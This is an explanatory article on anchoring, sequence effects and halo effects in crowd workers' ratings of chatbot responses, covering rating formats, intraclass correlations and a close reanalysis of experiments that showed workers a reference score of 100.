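# Anchoring and other cognitive biases in crowd workers' ratings of chatbot responses

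## How crowd workers rate chatbot responses

Chatbot developers pay people to judge the quality of their systems' responses. Many of these judges are crowd workers, who earn a fee for each small task they complete on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A worker's judgement depends on the response but also on unrelated features of the task, such as a score already on the screen, the previous item, or the side on which a response appears. Psychologists call systematic errors of this kind cognitive biases. A well-known one is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number or example they saw beforehand.

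Researchers turned to human judges because older automatic measures work badly on conversation. BLEU, for example, counts how many words a response shares with a reference response, usually written by a human, but a good reply may share none of them. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tested two other formulas, one for ease of reading and one for fit with the topic, on responses from three small neural chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. The correlations between the formulas and crowd workers' ratings ranged from −0.13 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

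### What the ratings are for

One use of crowd workers' ratings is to compare chatbots. *HARPO* (2026), which presents a chatbot that recommends products and media, showed workers a conversation with the systems' responses and collected either scores or choices between two responses. *MASCOT* (2026), which builds companion chatbots, recruited people through Prolific and collected both scores and choices.

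Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. They commonly fit a statistical model to people's judgements and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher under that model, so a bias in the ratings can end up in the chatbot. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for this kind of work. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review. These reviewers work under contract and may differ from crowd workers in training and pay, but their task is similar.

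The newest use of human ratings is to check model judges, which are language models that rate or compare responses in place of a person. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation, including translation, summarisation and dialogue. The share of papers using a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years studied. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, only 254 (37%) reported a comparison with human ratings. In a subset of papers that the team read by hand, judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

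A low correlation of that kind could come from errors in the judge or in the human ratings, so the quality of the human ratings matters even to a developer who plans to automate the work. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, concluded that model judges could not replace people in that setting, and suggested that models do the bulk sorting while people check the most important or risky decisions.

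### The task as a worker sees it

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) includes the screens from its Mechanical Turk experiment. A short Reddit exchange between "Person A" and "Person B" is at the top. In one version of the task, a reference response follows, with a value of 100 for readability and 100 for coherence. Three new responses to the same exchange, each from a different chatbot, appear below it.

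The workers rated each response by typing one number for readability and one for coherence. According to the instructions, a readable response is easy to understand, fluent and grammatical, and doesn't repeat a word several times in a row. A coherent response is relevant to the topic and context of the conversation. Each of the 77 workers rated responses in 50 exchanges, typing 300 numbers in all. They took 57 minutes on average, or about eleven seconds per number, including reading time.

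The answer field can also be a Likert scale, on which the worker picks one of a few fixed steps, such as 1 to 6 in Santhanam and Shaikh's study or 1 to 5 in *HARPO*. Because the steps are coarse, a worker who sees a small difference between two responses may still have to give both a 4. People also use the scale differently, and some avoid its ends.

Magnitude estimation lets workers choose any number in proportion to a response's quality, often relative to a reference response with a set value. *RankME* (2018), a study of short texts that three systems generated from structured data, explains that a worker doubles the reference's number for a text that seems twice as good and halves it for one that seems half as good. With a reference of 100, those ratings are 200 and 50. Santhanam and Shaikh converted the numbers to logarithms before analysing them, so that equal ratios count equally and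 the step from 50 to 100 is the same size as the step from 100 to 200.

In best-worst ranking, the worker orders several responses from best to worst. The order doesn't show how large the gaps are, or whether even the top response is any good. Ranking is fairly quick, though. Santhanam and Shaikh gave each task design to 40 workers. Ranking took 32.5 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the Likert scale and about 43 for magnitude estimation.

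In pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two responses or two conversations. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two randomly selected models side by side, for at least two turns each, and then chose which was more human-like on five steps from "Certainly A" through "Tie" to "Certainly B". The researchers turned 326 such comparisons into win rates and Elo scores, which come from chess. Paid data workers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* said that comparing responses was quicker and easier than rating them one at a time. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so three systems make three pairs and ten make 45. Statistical methods can rank many systems from only a sample of the pairs, as *RankME* demonstrated with an algorithm called TrueSkill.

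### Noise, leniency and shared bias

Workers' answers will contain errors whichever format a developer chooses. Suppose four workers rate a response that deserves a score of 60. Nobody can look up the deserved score of a real response, which is much of the difficulty. The invented numbers below split each rating into its parts.

| Worker | Deserved score | Shared bias | Leniency | Noise | Rating given |
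|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +10 | +8 | −5 | 73 |
| B | 60 | +10 | −6 | +3 | 67 |
| C | 60 | +10 | +5 | +4 | 79 |
| D | 60 | +10 | +1 | −2 | 69 |
| Average | 60 | +10 | +2 | 0 | 72 |

Noise is random error in a single rating, caused, for example, by a misread word or a lapse of attention. It would differ if the same worker rated the same response again. Worker leniency is one worker's general tendency to score higher or lower than others across items. A shared bias shifts all workers' ratings in the same direction, as might happen if they all saw a high number on their screens.

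Averaging reduces some of these errors more than others. The noise cancels exactly in the table only because the numbers are invented. In real data, it halves each time the number of ratings quadruples, so a large enough panel nearly eliminates it. In the table, 2 points of leniency remain because this small panel happens to have more generous workers than strict ones. Recruiting more workers reduces this error, but giving the same four workers more responses to rate does not. Researchers can also estimate each worker's leniency and subtract it. The shared bias stays at 10 points regardless of how many workers are on the panel.

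A bias that adds 10 points to every response would do little harm to a comparison between two chatbots, since both would gain equally. A bias does more harm when it favours some responses over others, such as the one that always appears first.

Comparing a model judge with averaged human ratings can also make the judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five people rated 198 responses from 1 to 5, with three ratings per response. A model judge agreed with the average ratings better than the people agreed with one another. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which had already reduced the noise in individual ratings, while the comparison between people used single ratings that were still noisy.

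### The intraclass correlation

To measure how far workers' ratings of the same items rise and fall together, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses, as opposed to differences between workers and noise. Statisticians measure variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the theory for medical measurements, and it carries over directly. Each rating is the sum of an overall mean, the response's own departure from that mean, the worker's leniency and noise. Two versions of the ICC follow:

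Consistency = response variance / (response variance + noise variance)

Absolute agreement = response variance / (response variance + leniency variance + noise variance)

Values normally lie between 0 and 1, although an estimate from a small sample can fall below zero by chance. A value below 0.5 means that the unwanted variation is larger than the variation of interest. Many researchers regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent.

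Consistency and absolute agreement can differ a lot. Suppose one worker rates three responses 60, 70 and 80, and another rates them 75, 85 and 95. Both put the responses in the same order with the same gaps, so consistency is 1. Absolute agreement is only 0.47, because the second worker's ratings are all 15 points higher. In Santhanam and Shaikh's study, readability ratings on the Likert scale had a consistency of 0.75 but an absolute agreement of 0.59. For best-worst ranking, both figures were 0.75. Workers can't be more or less generous overall when ranking, because they all assign the same set of ranks.

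Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that consistency between raters is enough for picking the highest and lowest items from a set that everyone has rated, while a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. A developer comparing two chatbots can therefore tolerate a generous worker who rates both, but leniency matters more if the developer will release a chatbot only if it averages 4 out of 5.

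There is a further choice, and it changes the figure more than most readers would expect. An ICC can describe the ratings of a single worker or the average of a whole panel. Averaging over *k* workers leaves the response variance as it was and divides the noise variance by *k*. If *r* is the consistency of a single worker's ratings, the consistency of the average is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If workers barely agree, with *r* = 0.10, the formula gives a reliability of 0.25 for the average of three workers' ratings, 0.53 for ten, 0.82 for forty and 0.90 for eighty. The figure rises because more ratings are averaged, not because individual workers judge better. Kramer and colleagues use the case of eighty raters to warn that a high figure for the average does not mean that individuals agree.

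Published ratings follow the formula closely. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbot answers to patients' questions about spinal surgery. For quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.524 and the three-rater ICC was 0.768. For relevance, the figures were 0.154 and 0.353, so even the three-rater averages reflected disagreement between raters more than differences between responses. The gap is much larger with large panels. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, which did not study chatbots, one group of 265 raters had a single-rater ICC of 0.31 for accuracy and an average-rater ICC of 0.99.

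An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which version they used, and they do not always do so. Santhanam and Shaikh do not say whether their figures describe one worker or the average of 40, but they probably describe the average. If 0.75 is the consistency of 40 workers' average Likert rating for readability, the formula implies a consistency of about 0.07 for one worker, 0.53 for 15 workers and 0.65 for 25. These predictions are close to what Santhanam and Shaikh found when they split the workers by speed, which was 0.58 for the 15 slowest and 0.61 for the 25 fastest.

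This affects how to read one of their main findings, that workers with no experience of such studies are more consistent than workers with some. In magnitude estimation with a reference of 100, the coherence ratings had a consistency of 0.92 among 33 inexperienced workers and 0.48 among seven experienced ones. If these figures describe averaged ratings, the difference in group size alone would produce consistencies of about 0.90 and 0.67, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. Experience may explain some of the rest, but seven people are too few to be sure.

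### Why consistency does not prove accuracy

Even a correctly labelled ICC measures only how closely the workers' ratings agree with one another. Kramer and colleagues distinguish this agreement from accuracy. For example, people tend to agree on which faces look trustworthy, but there is limited evidence that these impressions are correct.

Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every rater's bias doesn't change any form of the ICC, so the ICC can miss a bias that all raters share. In the example of the two workers and three responses, adding 10 points to all six scores would leave consistency at 1 and absolute agreement at 0.47.

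A shared bias can raise the ICC while making the ratings a worse measure of quality. Suppose that differences in quality between responses produce a variance of 100 and noise produces 200, so consistency is 100/300, or 0.33. If all the workers also give extra points for length, regardless of quality, and this adds 100 to the variance between responses, consistency rises to 200/400, or 0.50. The workers look more reliable because the formula counts any difference between responses on which they agree.

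A reference score could also raise agreement by giving workers a common starting point. Workers who choose their own numbers may start from quite different places, but a value of 100 on the screen starts them all at the same one. Leniency then varies less from worker to worker, and absolute agreement goes up even if everyone's ratings have moved too close to 100. Earlier researchers had found that workers were more consistent when they rated responses against a reference with a value of 100, and considered this a merit of the method. Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the workers were more consistent because the 100 had anchored them, and designed their experiment around this question.

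## What psychology shows about anchoring and order effects

The idea that a number on the screen could shift workers' ratings towards it comes from experiments on numerical estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

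Most later experiments keep these two steps, a comparison with the anchor followed by an estimate. Rating a chatbot's response against a reference response scored 100 is similar, but the developer chose the 100 rather than drawing it at random, so workers have some reason to take it seriously. The 100 also belongs to a different response from the one the worker is rating, whereas both questions in the wheel experiment were about the same percentage.

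Anchoring is harder to detect in magnitude estimation, because workers are supposed to score each response relative to a reference response set at 100. Ratings in exact proportion to the reference show only that workers followed the instructions. Anchoring would appear as a departure from that proportion, for example if a worker gave 65 instead of 50 to a response that seemed half as good as the reference.

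### Three explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. In a later version, which *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises, people consider values further and further from the anchor until they reach one that seems plausible enough. Someone who is unsure of the answer finds a range of values plausible, and so stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor.

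A worker who sees a reference of 100 would start there and adjust until the rating seems fair. If anything from 40 to 60 seems fair for a weak response and anything from 140 to 160 for a strong one, the worker types 60 and 140. The ratings are then pulled toward 100, and the gap between them is 80 points instead of the 100 between the midpoints of the two ranges. The effect should be largest for responses that are hard to judge, because the range of plausible ratings is wider.

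Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that adjustment cannot easily explain the effect of anchors that are plausible to begin with. They pointed to an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900, given anchors from $65,900 to $83,900. All the anchors were believable, so people had no clear reason to move away from them, yet the estimates still followed the anchors.

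Adjustment should also take time, so people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants, using plans fixed in advance. In one study, participants' estimates of river lengths averaged 1,567 km more with high anchors than with low ones, and anchoring was about the same with a two-minute limit as without one. None of the four studies found an effect of time pressure. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory, but they still think some kind of adjustment, perhaps with people moving back and forth, is the most promising explanation.

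Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that anchoring comes from selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. A person deciding whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might picture the whole north–south extent of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, picturing Louisiana is enough. What came to mind during the comparison is still easy to recall when the person estimates the river's length, and it tends to fit the anchor.

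On this explanation, a worker who sees a reference of 100 considers whether the new response is equally good. The worker notices evidence that it is, such as natural phrasing or a relevant detail, and pays less attention to faults. This leaves the worker with a better opinion of the response, so the effect should also appear in a written comment or in a choice between that response and another.

To test the idea, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some students compared the height of the gate with 150 metres or 25 metres, then estimated either its height or its width. When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates after the high anchor were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low anchor. When the dimension changed, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. If the number alone had caused the effect, switching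 from height to width should not have mattered. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each group had only about eight students. The result suggests that showing raters a reference score for readability should have little effect on their ratings of coherence.

In their second study, answers shifted away from the anchor, the opposite of anchoring, when the two questions were about sufficiently different things. A human-written reference response could have this effect if workers see it as a different kind of response from the chatbot's. They would then rate the chatbot's responses too far below 100.

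Later evidence on selective recall is mixed. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, supported it by finding no anchoring when the estimate itself brought to mind the same information as the comparison. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which varied many features of the task across 1,968 participants, also reported results that fit adjustment better than selective recall.

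Frederick and Mochon explain anchoring as scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how large other numbers feel but not the person's impression of the object. Someone who has just considered 800 metres finds 300 metres small, and so gives a larger number for the Eiffel Tower's height to express the same impression of it. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes some of the supporting evidence. Estimating a raccoon's weight influences a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight does not. A price also works as an anchor for a camera even if people have only compared it with the price of a GPS device.

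Suppose a worker thinks a response is decent. With a 100 on the screen, 50 feels like a low mark, so the worker types 70. Without the 100, the same worker might have typed 50.

This possibility matters most for interpreting the ratings, because a worker's rating changes while their opinion of the response does not. If all the workers see the same reference and it distorts the scale in the same way for all of them, the responses keep their ranking, so a developer can still tell which of two chatbots did better in that task. But the developer can't compare the average ratings with those from a task with a different reference or none, and a fixed pass mark loses its meaning.

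A developer could test for scale distortion by having workers rate some responses beside the reference and others without it, then choose between pairs with one response from each group. If the reference raises the ratings but workers don't choose those responses more often, it has probably changed only how they use the scale. If workers also choose those responses more often, the reference has changed their opinions too.

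Bahník's own experiment counts against scale distortion as the main cause of anchoring in the usual two-step design. Each of 512 participants compared the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers of metres from a simulated slot machine. They estimated the sizes only after making all 13 comparisons, so 12 other questions in metres came between each comparison and its estimate. These should have overwritten any distortion. Even so, estimates rose by an average of 234 metres as an object's own anchor went from 1 to 1,000. The previous object's anchor had an effect of about 18 metres, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

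In sequential anchoring, one estimate pulls the next one towards itself, even when the next one is about a different object. *Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) replicated this effect. Scale distortion explains it better than selective recall does, since memories about a raccoon are little help in judging a giraffe. A task with a reference response resembles sequential anchoring, because the score of 100 belongs to a different response. Scale distortion may therefore affect crowd workers' ratings, though the effect may be small. In Bahník's 2021 experiment, a previous estimate that was 1,000 metres higher raised the next one by only about 35 metres, and it was unclear whether this held across objects.

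### How well anchoring replicates

The anchoring effect is much better established than any explanation of it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* retested 13 effects, including anchoring with an explicit comparison, in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If answers are normally distributed, the average person who has seen a high anchor gives a higher answer than about four in five people who have seen a low one. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, but it varied widely between studies. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or came from a different dimension than the answer, and when people had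 incentives to be accurate. The finding on incentives differs from Tversky and Kahneman's and from that of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which found that incentives made little or no difference. It is therefore unclear whether paying workers for accuracy would reduce anchoring.

The metastudy also found that anchoring was stronger when people had to hold something else in mind and when the anchor was more extreme, and weaker among people who felt they knew the subject. A page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect, so moving the reference score to an earlier screen in a rating task may not do much to reduce anchoring.

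There is poor evidence that incidental anchors, numbers that people see but have no reason to think about, affect judgments. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported that such numbers affected people's estimates, which would mean that diners pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated an experiment on sales estimates in about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, found no significant effect in three further studies, although anchors worked well when people were explicitly asked to compare them with the price. They concluded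 that a number anchors people only if they think about it.

A worker's screen usually shows several incidental numbers, such as the payment for the task or the number of items left. On this evidence, developers need not worry much about them. A reference score is a greater concern because workers must think about it to rate anything.

The answer format may also matter. Two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues replaced the usual open number field. With a visual scale, the evidence for anchoring was mixed, and when people chose between two options there was none. These results are not enough to conclude that sliders and pairwise comparisons are immune to anchoring, as the two-option study had only 60 participants, who judged whether a grid contained more b's or d's.

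Screening out susceptible workers is unlikely to solve the problem of anchoring. Weber and Röseler (2025) found anchoring in their participants overall but could not reliably measure how susceptible each person was. A developer who tried to exclude the most susceptible workers would mostly be selecting on measurement error.

In nearly all of these experiments, people answered questions about prices or facts, such as the length of a river. People may be less certain about the coherence of a chatbot's response, and so easier to anchor, but we can't tell from experiments on prices and facts.

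### Effects of the previous item

A worker who rates dozens of responses in a row may anchor on the rating they have just given, even without a reference score. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, describe how this could work. The worker starts from the previous score and adjusts it by comparing the new item with the last one. If the worker focuses on similarities, the new score stays close to the old one, which is called assimilation. The researchers cite, among other work, a 2006 study of gymnastics judges by Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner. Contrast moves the new score away from the previous one, because an excellent response raises the standard for the next and a terrible response lowers it. If a response deserves 60 and the one before it got 90, assimilation might produce a 65 and contrast a 55.

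The two effects leave opposite signs in the data. Researchers can look for them by fitting an equation such as

Rating = constant + *a* × previous rating + *b* × deserved score + noise

Experts' ratings, or the average of many workers' ratings, can be used in place of the deserved score. The value of *a* is zero if the previous rating has no influence, positive if there is assimilation, and negative if there is contrast.

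Worker leniency can also make *a* positive. A generous worker gives one high rating after another, which looks like assimilation even if each rating is independent of the last. Subtracting each worker's average from their ratings removes most of this problem. A value of *a* near zero is ambiguous too, because assimilation in some workers can cancel contrast in others.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process will soon correct itself. Tversky and Kahneman describe how most people think black is due after a long run of red on a roulette wheel. A worker who expects about half of a chatbot's responses to be acceptable may likewise become suspicious after accepting four in a row and reject the fifth. The data would contain too many switches between answers and too few long runs. Mathur and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues found evidence of this fallacy in the decisions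 of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

Like contrast, the gambler's fallacy makes *a* negative, so the sign alone cannot separate them. Contrast depends on how good the previous response was, while the gambler's fallacy depends on the worker's previous answers. Suppose a worker has accepted two responses, one excellent and the other barely adequate. Contrast should make the worker judge the next response more harshly if the excellent one came last. Under the gambler's fallacy, their order should not matter, but the worker should become more likely to reject the next response as the run of acceptances gets longer.

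### Overall impressions and the halo effect

Order can also matter within a single item, especially when a worker reads a whole conversation and gives it one score. Primacy means that early information influences the overall judgement more than later information does, and recency means the reverse. In a simple example of early information having too much influence, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, so larger numbers at the start led to larger estimates.

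Researchers can look for order effects in chatbot ratings by having one group of workers rate each turn of a conversation separately and another group rate the whole conversation. They can then estimate how much each turn's quality contributes to the overall score. Primacy would give more weight to early turns and recency to the last turns. Unequal weights are not always an error, though. If the user asked for a train time and the chatbot gave it only in its last turn, that turn should count for more.

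The halo effect is the influence of one quality on the rating of another. For example, a fluent response may get a high score for coherence even if it doesn't address the user's question. Typically, the two sets of ratings correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do. That is hard to establish from ratings alone, since better chatbots tend to be both more fluent and more coherent. A cleaner test is to add grammatical mistakes to a response without changing its meaning, and check whether its coherence rating falls. Like a shared preference for long responses, a halo that most workers share can raise the ICC.

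## Experiments that add a reference score of 100

Two experiments by the same research group provide the main evidence on whether a reference score changes crowd workers' ratings of chatbot responses. In 2019, Santhanam and Shaikh compared four rating formats, two of which had a reference. In 2020, Santhanam and colleagues compared ratings with and without a reference of 100. In both experiments, workers rated responses from three small chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. These chatbots were far weaker than current ones, and their pre-2020 designs tended to produce dull, generic replies.

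### Four rating formats

In the 2019 experiment, a separate group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers used each format to judge responses to 50 conversations. One group used a Likert scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the responses from best to worst. The other two groups used magnitude estimation, with the human-written Reddit reply as the reference.

For the fixed-reference group, that human reply always had a score of 100, as in *RankME*, and workers could give the chatbots' responses any number from 0 to 999. For the computed-reference group, the reply's score varied between conversations. Formulas for ease of reading and fit with the topic determined its readability and coherence scores. Santhanam and Shaikh included this group to test whether a constant 100 was anchoring the workers.

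The fixed reference produced the most consistent ratings, with an ICC of 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence. The computed reference produced 0.83 and 0.81, and the Likert scale 0.75 and 0.83. Ratings made with a reference were therefore more consistent than Likert ratings, except for coherence with the computed reference.

Santhanam and Shaikh also looked at whether responses with high readability ratings had high coherence ratings. On the Likert scale, the two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.1, but the correlation was 0.79 with the fixed reference and 0.77 with the computed one. They suggested that the workers had anchored on the reference's value.

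However, a constant anchor can't produce such a correlation by itself. If all ratings move the same fraction of the way towards 100, the responses keep their order on both qualities and the correlation stays the same. Anchoring could raise the correlation if the analysis pooled individual workers' ratings and some workers were more susceptible than others, because the more susceptible workers would give higher numbers for both qualities. A halo effect could also raise it if workers first decided how a response compared with the human reply overall and then gave similar numbers for both qualities.

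### A replication with the same responses

*A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same chatbot responses and 163 submissions from Prolific workers, who all spoke English as their first language. The table gives the original result first and the replication second.

| Format | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Correlation between readability and coherence |
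|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Fixed reference of 100 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.06 |
| Computed reference | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.24 |
| Best-worst ranking | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.48 |

The Likert scale did as well as the two formats with a reference, and the high correlations disappeared. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2022) compared this replication with several others in *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG*. They calculated that the Likert scale's ICCs rose by 25% on average, counting both consistency and absolute agreement, while those for the fixed reference fell by 7%.

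The original correlations may have come from the way Santhanam and Shaikh processed their data. Braggaar and colleagues found that the pair had transformed the magnitude estimation scores before the analysis, apparently by converting them to ranks. They tried several times to contact the pair but could not reproduce this step, so they used their own raw scores.

The published ICCs also appear to have been calculated from ranks. In both formats with a reference, the original consistency and absolute agreement values match to two decimal places. This is normal for rankings, where raters can't differ in leniency, but not for magnitude estimation. In the replication, raw readability scores with the fixed reference had a consistency of 0.89 and an absolute agreement of 0.81.

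The two qualities also seem to correlate more strongly in ranks than in raw scores. Best-worst ranking gave a correlation of about 0.5 in both studies, while the raw scores in the replication gave correlations between 0.06 and 0.24. The difference between 0.79 and 0.1 in the original study may therefore come mostly from comparing ranks with raw scores.

The formats also differed in what workers rated. According to Braggaar and colleagues, workers using the Likert scale rated four responses per conversation, including the human one, whereas workers given a reference rated only the three chatbots' responses. The conversations also differed slightly across the four surveys. An ICC depends on how much the rated responses vary in quality, so these differences make it harder to attribute a higher or lower ICC to the format.

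Braggaar and colleagues also correlated their average ratings of each response with the original averages. For coherence, the correlation was 0.82 on the Likert scale and 0.77 with the fixed reference. For readability, it was 0.64 on the Likert scale and 0.39 with the fixed reference. The 0.39 is surprisingly low, because the correlation should be about 0.92 if both sets of averages were as reliable as their ICCs of 0.95 and 0.89 imply and both groups of workers were judging the same thing. Some of the shortfall could come from the unexplained transformation and some from differences between the two platforms' workers. But close agreement within a group of 40 workers may also not carry over to another group of 40.

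### Ratings with and without the reference

The 2019 experiment did not test magnitude estimation without a reference, so it could not isolate the reference's effect. Santhanam and colleagues added that condition in 2020 and randomly assigned 77 workers to four groups. Two groups saw the human reply with scores of 100 each for readability and coherence, and two saw neither the reply nor the scores. Within each pair, one group rated both qualities on the same screen and the other rated them on separate screens.

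| Screens | Reference | Workers | Average rating | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities together | None | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both qualities together | 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| One quality per screen | None | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| One quality per screen | 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

The average rating was 14.0 points higher with the reference when workers rated readability and coherence on the same screen, and 7.8 points higher when they rated them on separate screens. On the combined screen, the average for readability was 64.97 without the reference and 83.13 with it, and the average for coherence was 52.89 without it and 62.74 with it. Santhanam and colleagues concluded that the reference had anchored the workers, and that separate screens might weaken the effect.

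The reference consisted of a number and a human reply, and workers saw both or neither, so Santhanam and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which part mattered. The reply alone might have changed the ratings, because it shows what a good answer looks like and where the conversation was heading. A worker who can't follow a Reddit exchange about Formula 1, for example, may understand it better after reading a real reply. The workers probably did read the replies, because those with a reference took longer on average. On the combined screen they took 66 minutes, 11 minutes longer than those without one, and on separate screens the difference was 4 minutes.

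The published averages also combine all three chatbots, so they can't show whether the reference changed which one was rated highest, the result a developer would most want to know.

### Bias or a change of unit

In magnitude estimation, the reference also sets the unit of measurement. In an example from a Hanover College guide, a stimulus that seems twice as intense as a standard worth 20 should get 40. If the standard were worth 100, the correct answer would be 200, and the higher answer would not be evidence of bias.

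The workers without a reference had to choose their own scale. Their averages of about 60 suggest that many of them marked out of 100. On such a scale 100 means a perfect response, but for the workers with a reference it meant a response as good as the human reply, and real Reddit replies are often far from perfect.

Suppose a worker marking out of 100 would give the human reply 80 and a chatbot's response 60. If the human reply's score is instead fixed at 100, the chatbot's response should get 60/80 × 100, or 75. The rating rises by 15 points even though the worker's opinion of the response hasn't changed.

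This could explain the whole difference between the groups. On the combined screen, a change of unit alone would raise the average from 58.92 to 72.94 if workers without a reference would have rated the human replies at about 81. The same calculation gives 78 for readability and 84 for coherence, and 89 for the average on separate screens. These are all believable ratings for replies written by Reddit users, but the workers without a reference never rated the human replies, so the study can't confirm these figures.

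The readability and coherence ratings fit a change of unit somewhat better than a simple pull towards 100. A change of unit multiplies all the ratings, which widens the gaps between them, and the gap between readability and coherence widened from 12 points to 20. A pull that closed a fixed fraction of the distance to 100 would have narrowed that gap, because coherence ratings started further from 100 and so would have moved more. If people anchor more when they are unsure, coherence should also have risen more because it is the more subjective quality, but readability rose more. A single change of unit doesn't fit perfectly either, since readability rose by 28% and coherence by 19%. Workers could have used a different unit for each quality, though. With about 20 workers in each group, chance could also have produced the pattern.

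The word "bias" is also open to objection. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that a number someone chose may carry information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Moving an estimate towards the wheel's number plainly makes it worse. In these experiments, however, the researchers used the 100 to show workers how they wanted a human reply scored, so a worker who ignored it would have been disobeying the instructions.

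Workers may have both changed their unit and anchored on 100, hesitating to give numbers far from it. Both explanations predict the higher averages, so the averages aren't evidence for one over the other.

### A few workers account for most of the difference

Santhanam and colleagues also divided each group into workers who took more or less than the average time. They found that the slower workers were more strongly anchored. In their table of average ratings by speed, however, some of the group sizes appear to be swapped. It lists 7 faster and 11 slower workers for the combined screen without a reference. With those sizes, the group's average would be 51.92, but the reported average is 58.92. With 11 faster and 7 slower workers, the average comes out at 58.92:

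(11 × 71.19 + 7 × 39.65) / 18 = 58.92

Both separate-screen groups need the same correction. The corrected sizes also match those the paper gives with its ICCs by speed. The table below uses them, with the number of workers in brackets.

| Screens | Speed | Average without reference | Average with reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities together | Faster | 71.19 (11) | 73.53 (11) | +2.3 |
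| Both qualities together | Slower | 39.65 (7) | 72.35 (11) | +32.7 |
| One quality per screen | Faster | 61.96 (14) | 64.02 (14) | +2.1 |
| One quality per screen | Slower | 58.75 (4) | 83.00 (5) | +24.3 |

Among the 50 faster workers, ratings were only about 2 points higher with the reference. Nearly all of the effect came from the 27 slower workers, in groups of 4 to 11.

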